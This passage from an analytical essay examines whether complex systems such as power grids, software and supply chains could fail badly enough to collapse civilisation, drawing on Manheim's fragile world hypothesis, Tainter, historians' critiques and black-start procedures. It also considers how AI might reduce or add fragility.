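| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Unlikely, because nobody had a full specification of how all the plants, rules and protective devices should act together |
| US ground stop, 2026 | Unclear until investigators establish the cause |

Proofs seem most useful where one organisation controls all the parts. Farahbakhsh and colleagues, for example, proved that a gaming platform's management software recovers from a whole class of shocks. Where several organisations are involved, each would have to disclose how its part behaves when overloaded or restarting, and keep that description up to date. AI could do much of the writing, but it cannot make the companies share the information. A proof about one device might also settle very little, since HPE already says its device in the ground stop worked as configured.

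### Shared blind spots

If one model writes, tests and reviews a program, a case it overlooked in the code may also be missing from the tests and the review. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one flaw in ten. If they miss flaws independently, one flaw in a hundred gets past both, but if the second misses half of the flaws that the first missed, one in twenty does.

People share blind spots too. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students had written separately, and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of questions, when two AI models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Copies of the same model probably give the same wrong answer more often.

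Rubinstein and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, both used Claude Code to check the proof, so the AI that had helped to write it also helped to check it. This mattered little, because the results came from separate programs that other people could run themselves. Most code reviews have no such independent check, but a company can at least have a different developer's model review the code.

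Several AI models can also catch problems that people miss. On the day Alpöge's proof came out, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. According to Torres, an expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of it going online, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models.

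### Repairing the systems that AI needs

AI models run in data centres that depend on electricity, networks and cloud software, so an outage can cut engineers off from the AI they would use to fix it. On 18 November 2025, for example, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare made ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours.

Suppose an outage takes four hours to repair without AI and one hour with it. After some years of relying on AI, the staff are out of practice and need twelve hours without it. If the AI is unavailable in one outage out of twenty, the average repair takes about an hour and a half, down from four hours. But one outage in twenty now takes twelve hours instead of four, and it is likely to be a large one, because large outages are the most likely to disable the AI as well.

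Grid operators prepare for a similar problem by keeping some plants that can start without outside power. A company could keep an AI model on its own machines, with a backup generator. It could also have its staff practise repairs without AI, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. These precautions cost money every year and may go unused for a decade, so companies will be tempted to skip them.

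### Whether premise 3 is answered or moved

If AI understood a system and people did not, premise 3 would still be true as worded, because human understanding would still limit what people could do. But it would matter less, because AI would be doing much of the work. The argument would then need the broader premise that the combined understanding of the people and AI maintaining a system limits how well they can deal with failures. AI might raise that limit a great deal.

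When somebody has stated the right property and a checker has confirmed it, people can rely on the result without understanding the proof. Without such a check, an engineer who lets an AI adjust a power grid doesn't need to understand every adjustment, but does need some way to tell when the AI is wrong. Bainbridge raised the same problem about plant operators. People also still have to decide what the system is for, including which customers should lose power first in a shortage.

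Naur would have asked whether the AI has a theory of the program. A good model can explain many programs and change them sensibly, and it can reread the code in minutes after the original team has left, so losing that team is less serious than Naur thought. But there is evidence that agents' changes make later work harder, which suggests that agents often miss part of the design, as Naur's group B did.

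Relying on AI's understanding is worthwhile if its mistakes are rarer than people's and don't all happen at once. They are probably already rarer on many tasks. But if thousands of organisations rely on the same few models, one mistake could affect all of them on the same day.

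## Whether failures could reach the scale of civilisation

Every failure described so far ended, and none did lasting damage to a whole country. Such failures could grow into a collapse of civilisation only if several more things were true, which Manheim set out in 2020 as the fragile world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

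Like Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable, the claim that collapse is nearly certain in the long run is weaker than it sounds, because any constant yearly risk eventually adds up to near-certainty, even if fragility never rises. But if the risk is 0.1% a year this century and halves in each century after that, the chance that a collapse ever happens is only about 18%. The long-run chance of collapse therefore depends heavily on whether people can keep reducing the yearly risk.

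### The assumptions behind the fragile world hypothesis

Manheim thinks they will not, on three assumptions, and accepts that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

1. In at least one critical system, such as farming, communications or transport, new technology keeps increasing efficiency at the expense of resilience.
2. Economic growth does not create so many spare resources that resilience becomes easy to afford.
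3. Some fragility stays hard to find, so people fail to anticipate at least some failures.

The assumption about efficiency has to hold for only one critical system, so it could be true even if many technologies improve resilience. Manheim gives fault-tolerant computing as an example that arguably improves both efficiency and resilience, but thinks most new technology makes systems less resilient. In an ecosystem, several species can often do the same job, and a disease that kills one may spare the others. Engineers usually back up a system with a near-identical copy, which may fail for the same reason as the original.

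Firms also have an economic reason to invest too little in resilience. Suppose a backup system costs a firm $1 million a year and prevents average annual losses of $600,000 to the firm and $3 million to other people. Society as a whole would gain $2.6 million a year, but the firm would lose $400,000, so it doesn't buy the backup. A firm can't lose more than its own business, however much harm its failure does to others.

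After the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down a pigment factory, carmakers discovered a hidden fragility in their supply chains. They had several suppliers of metallic paint but could not see that all of them bought pigment from that factory.

Fragile systems do not by themselves cause a collapse. Manheim adds three preconditions:

- people can no longer go back to simpler systems, because they have scrapped the equipment or lost the skills;
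- failures are rare enough that people build systems far more complex than they can maintain or replace before one fails;
- failures spread from system to system, or many systems share a point of failure.

The least obvious condition is that failures must be rare. People would repair a system that failed every month, or stop relying on it, but if it fails once in thirty years, they have three decades to build other things on top of it. Manheim (2018), in an earlier draft titled *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, calls this a "complexity overhang". Airlines partly avoid this problem because their investigators also learn from near misses, which are much more common than crashes.

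Manheim finds each of these claims plausible, but the argument depends on all six. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be 26%. The claims probably support one another to some extent, so the real figure could be higher, but it is hard to see how it could be close to 100%.

Manheim's fragile world hypothesis is a response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, as nuclear weapons might have done if anyone could build one from glass, metal and a battery. Manheim worries that white and grey balls could do the same as they accumulate. Bostrom argues that general protection against black balls would require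 much more surveillance and global governance. Surveillance does little about fragility because nobody creates it on purpose, so Manheim wants more research on technologies that make systems resilient. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. Manheim does not define complete collapse, which makes the fragile world hypothesis harder to test.

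### Tainter on the cost of complexity

Joseph Tainter (1988) studied past societies that collapsed in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*. He defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of social and political complexity, taking no more than a few decades. He uses "complexity" to mean features such as specialised occupations, social ranks and central administration, so his evidence applies to power grids and software only by analogy.

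Naked Capitalism's *Is a Tainter Style Collapse in Our Future* (2011) lists the main premises of Tainter's book: societies are organisations for solving problems, they need energy to keep running, greater complexity takes more resources per person, and investment in complexity often reaches a point of diminishing returns.

Suppose a kingdom appoints 100 officials to organise irrigation, and the new canals feed 10,000 more people. Another 100 officials extend the canals to poorer land and feed 3,000 more, and a third 100 feed only 500. If each group of officials, with their guards and clerks, eats as much as 1,000 people, the third group eats more food than it adds. Each appointment may have been a sensible response to a shortage, but the kingdom now has less in reserve when a drought or an invasion comes. A new source of energy or a conquest can sustain the added complexity for a while.

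In Tainter's view, collapse can then be a rational way to cut costs. Some people in the late Roman Empire supported the invaders, who cost them less than the imperial government did. But Tainter accepts that collapse may be a disaster for people who cannot produce their own food. They were a minority in the ancient world but make up nearly the whole population of a modern industrial country.

Tainter also argues that a society can collapse only in a power vacuum. When the Byzantine Empire weakened, its rivals took over and governed its territory. Today almost every country has neighbours that could do the same, or could send help, so by this reasoning a modern collapse would have to affect most countries at about the same time. The argument therefore depends heavily on Manheim's condition that failures spread or share a cause.

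### What historians object to

Many historians doubt that the ancient cases were collapses. *Demystifying Collapse* (Haldon, Chase and colleagues, 2020) objects that the word reduces generations of experience to a single event and ignores the choices people made. Most people in the late Roman world lived much as before most of the time, and raids affected only a few towns at once. The gloomiest descriptions come from a tiny educated elite. Historians have good records of the Spanish and Ottoman empires, which took two or three centuries to break up, and would not usually call either case a collapse.

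Haldon and colleagues would reserve the word "collapse" for cases that meet four conditions: the society's main institutions and relationships disappear, this happens within years or decades, the effects are lasting and irreversible, and the society suffers a large loss of assets such as population, trade and knowledge. They suggest calling anything slower or more uneven a transformation.

The fall of Rome leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how much collapsed. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a series on a history blog, finds a lot of continuity in language, culture and religion after the western empire fell, but a more mixed picture for cities and government. *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* says that most collapses have several causes, so it is hard to attribute any of them to diminishing returns alone.

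Better measurements exist for the Pueblo societies of the south-western United States, a region that includes one of Tainter's main cases. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) used eight centuries of yearly building and climate records and found that resilience declined before four of five major transformations. This supports the idea that a society can become fragile before it breaks down, but not the idea that complexity made it fragile.

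The historians' objections weaken the claim that civilisations regularly collapse under their own complexity, but they do not rule out a faster collapse in future. A modern city cannot feed itself for long without transport and electricity, whereas Roman farmers could keep growing food after the state stopped collecting taxes.

### How a global catastrophe might build up

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) examines how a shock could become a global catastrophe, with the death of 10% of humanity as a rough threshold. It distinguishes the hazard (the event that starts the trouble), vulnerability (the weaknesses that let it do harm) and amplification (the process that enlarges the harm). When the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, the hazard was one stuck ship and the vulnerability was that so much trade used one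 canal. The disruption cost billions of dollars.

A latent risk does harm only if circumstances change. For example, people might cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If they had to stop suddenly, perhaps because of another disaster, the planet would warm very quickly.

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that closer connections, less diversity and more dependence on technology have made the world more vulnerable. The number of air passengers rose from 2 billion to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019, which helps diseases spread, and much of the world's food comes from a few kinds of grain. They acknowledge that the same trends protect against small shocks. They borrow the example of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all do.

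The paper offers a framework and does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Because it cites Manheim for the claim that people often cannot undo increases in complexity, it does not independently support that part of the fragile world hypothesis. It adds more on recovery. Survivors of a collapse might struggle to industrialise again because earlier generations had used up the easily reached fuel, although they could salvage metal from the ruins. EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* describes a weaker version of Manheim's hypothesis, in which collapse is not inevitable but deserves attention because recovery would be so difficult.

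In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University applies similar reasoning to AI. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover until an event it could once have survived causes it to collapse.

The paper illustrates this with a story set in 2040. By then AI has flooded the media with fakes, eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and made surveillance routine. An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids then cuts off electricity to billions of people across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, people don't believe official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

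Kasirzadeh presents this scenario as a thought experiment and does not estimate the probability of any step. Its trigger is an attack, so it illustrates accumulated weakness rather than an accident caused by complexity. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past societies collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. But the pandemic is an awkward example because it disrupted almost every country within months without causing civilisation to collapse.

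### From an outage to a collapse

Each of these accounts depends on failures that people cannot repair in time. In 2003 some North Americans were without power for four days. Spain and Portugal restored their transmission grids in less than a day, Microsoft's email was out for about a day, and US flights resumed in under five hours. In every case the people making repairs could use systems that still worked, such as a neighbouring grid, the telephone network or another company's software.

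This record is reassuring about ordinary failures, but it contains no case in which everything nearby had failed too. The sizes of past blackouts do not show how likely such a case is, because a grid cannot lose more power than its customers use, and a blackout cannot pass directly to an unconnected grid. On the western US grid, blackouts become about half as common each time their size doubles. Extending that pattern would predict a blackout of more than 160,000 megawatts about once in 180 years, but the calculation ignores both limits.

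How long a failure lasts probably matters more than its size. A hospital with three days of diesel can get through a two-day blackout with little harm, but a ten-day blackout leaves it without power for a week unless somebody delivers more fuel. Water companies, phone networks and food warehouses also have limited reserves, so the harm can rise sharply as one after another runs out.

### Restarting a dead grid

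The hardest test is a large grid that has gone completely dead and has no live neighbour. Operators then need a black start, which means rebuilding the grid from plants that can start without outside power:

1. A hydroelectric plant, or a gas turbine with its own batteries or diesel generator, starts up.
2. Operators use its power to energise a line to a larger plant, which needs electricity for its pumps and fans before it can generate any.
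3. They reconnect customers in small blocks. If a block is too large, the frequency drops and the plants shut down again.
4. They build up several separate areas in this way, match their frequency and voltage, and join them.

A newly energised line carries almost no power, and lines that carry little power tend to push the voltage up, as they did in Spain. Demand is also hard to predict, because after a long blackout every refrigerator in a district starts at once. A mistake can black out an area that operators have just restored. Spain and Portugal avoided some of this work because they had live lines from France and Morocco.

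Operators also have to communicate with power stations and substations throughout a black start, and telecommunications need electricity. Phone masts and exchanges have backup batteries or generators, but these eventually run out. Suppose a black start takes 16 hours with working communications and proceeds at a fifth of the speed without them. If the backup power lasts 20 hours, the grid is back after 16. If it lasts only 8 hours, half the work is still left and takes another 40, so the blackout lasts 48 hours. Fuel deliveries could extend the backup, but drivers need to know where to go, and most fuel pumps run on electricity.

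Manheim describes a similar trap in computer networks. Two protocols might come to need each other to start, because engineers set up the first before the second existed. If the whole network went down, engineers would have to return to an older version, and they might have to send it out by post. That would work only if the postal service could operate without the network.

These traps would probably prolong an outage rather than make it permanent. Grid operators commonly have their own communication links with backup power, and if those fail, someone can drive to a substation with written instructions. Buldyrev and colleagues' model, in which interdependent networks collapse abruptly, leaves out repairs and backups like these.

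Protective devices may spread a blackout when they disconnect lines and power stations, but they save most of the equipment from damage, so operators can restart it within hours. A blackout would probably last for months only if something destroyed equipment on a large scale, such as a war, an attack or an extreme natural event. Large transformers can take more than a year to replace, and a country that lost hundreds at once might not get enough replacements.

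Even then, Manheim thinks some self-sufficient groups would survive a near-complete loss of food supplies. The greater danger in that account is that shortages would lead groups to fight over what remained, and the outcome would then depend more on politics than on engineering.

### What AI changes

AI could strengthen the assumption that efficiency displaces resilience. Suppose a shop keeps ten days of stock because its forecasts are poor. If AI improves the forecasts enough that the shop needs only four, it saves money but would run out during a seven-day interruption in deliveries. AI could also make it harder to return to simpler methods if staff lose practice in them, or easier if it helps people rebuild systems whose designers have left.

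Whether AI leads firms to keep more spare resources depends more on the price of those resources than on how rich AI makes people. The firm in the earlier example would lose $400,000 a year by buying a backup system, even if its profits doubled. If AI cut the cost of the backup from $1 million to $500,000, the firm would gain $100,000 a year by buying it. Manheim cites an optimistic scenario in which resources grow so much faster than demand that resilience becomes easy to afford, and another in which competition uses up the surplus. A government could also require the backup or pay for part of it.

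AI matters most to the assumption that some fragility stays hard to find. Manheim acknowledged in 2018 that computer simulation might overturn this assumption. Simulation could check combinations of failures much faster than experts can. Among 200 systems, there are about 1.3 million groups of three. If an expert spent an hour considering what would happen when all three systems in a group failed together, checking every group would take more than 600 years of full-time work. A simulation that took one second per group would finish in about 15 days.

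For code, this assumption is already weaker than it was in 2020. AI has found thousands of security flaws, some of which people had missed for years, and has proved that some programs are free of whole classes of error. But the carmakers' weakness was in their supply chain, and to find it an AI would have needed to know where each paint supplier bought its pigment, which no carmaker knew. The 15-day simulation would also need an accurate description of how each of the 200 systems behaves when it is overloaded or restarting, and many owners have never written one or would not share it.

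The hypothesis would be wrong only if people also repaired the weaknesses they found. In at least one project, patching lagged far behind discovery, and hurried patching seems to have contributed to the NSA's outage in November 2026. The complexity overhang could also grow if AI prevents most small failures but misses a few large ones, because people would have longer to build on systems whose weaknesses they don't know about. Deliberate tests could replace some of the warnings that small failures would have given, for example if grid operators regularly practised a black start with the phones switched off.

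Easier detection of flaws has made the hypothesis less secure but has not yet refuted it. AI was already finding thousands of software flaws when a design flaw stopped US flights in November 2026, yet according to the FAA administrator, neither the agency nor its contractor had noticed that flaw.
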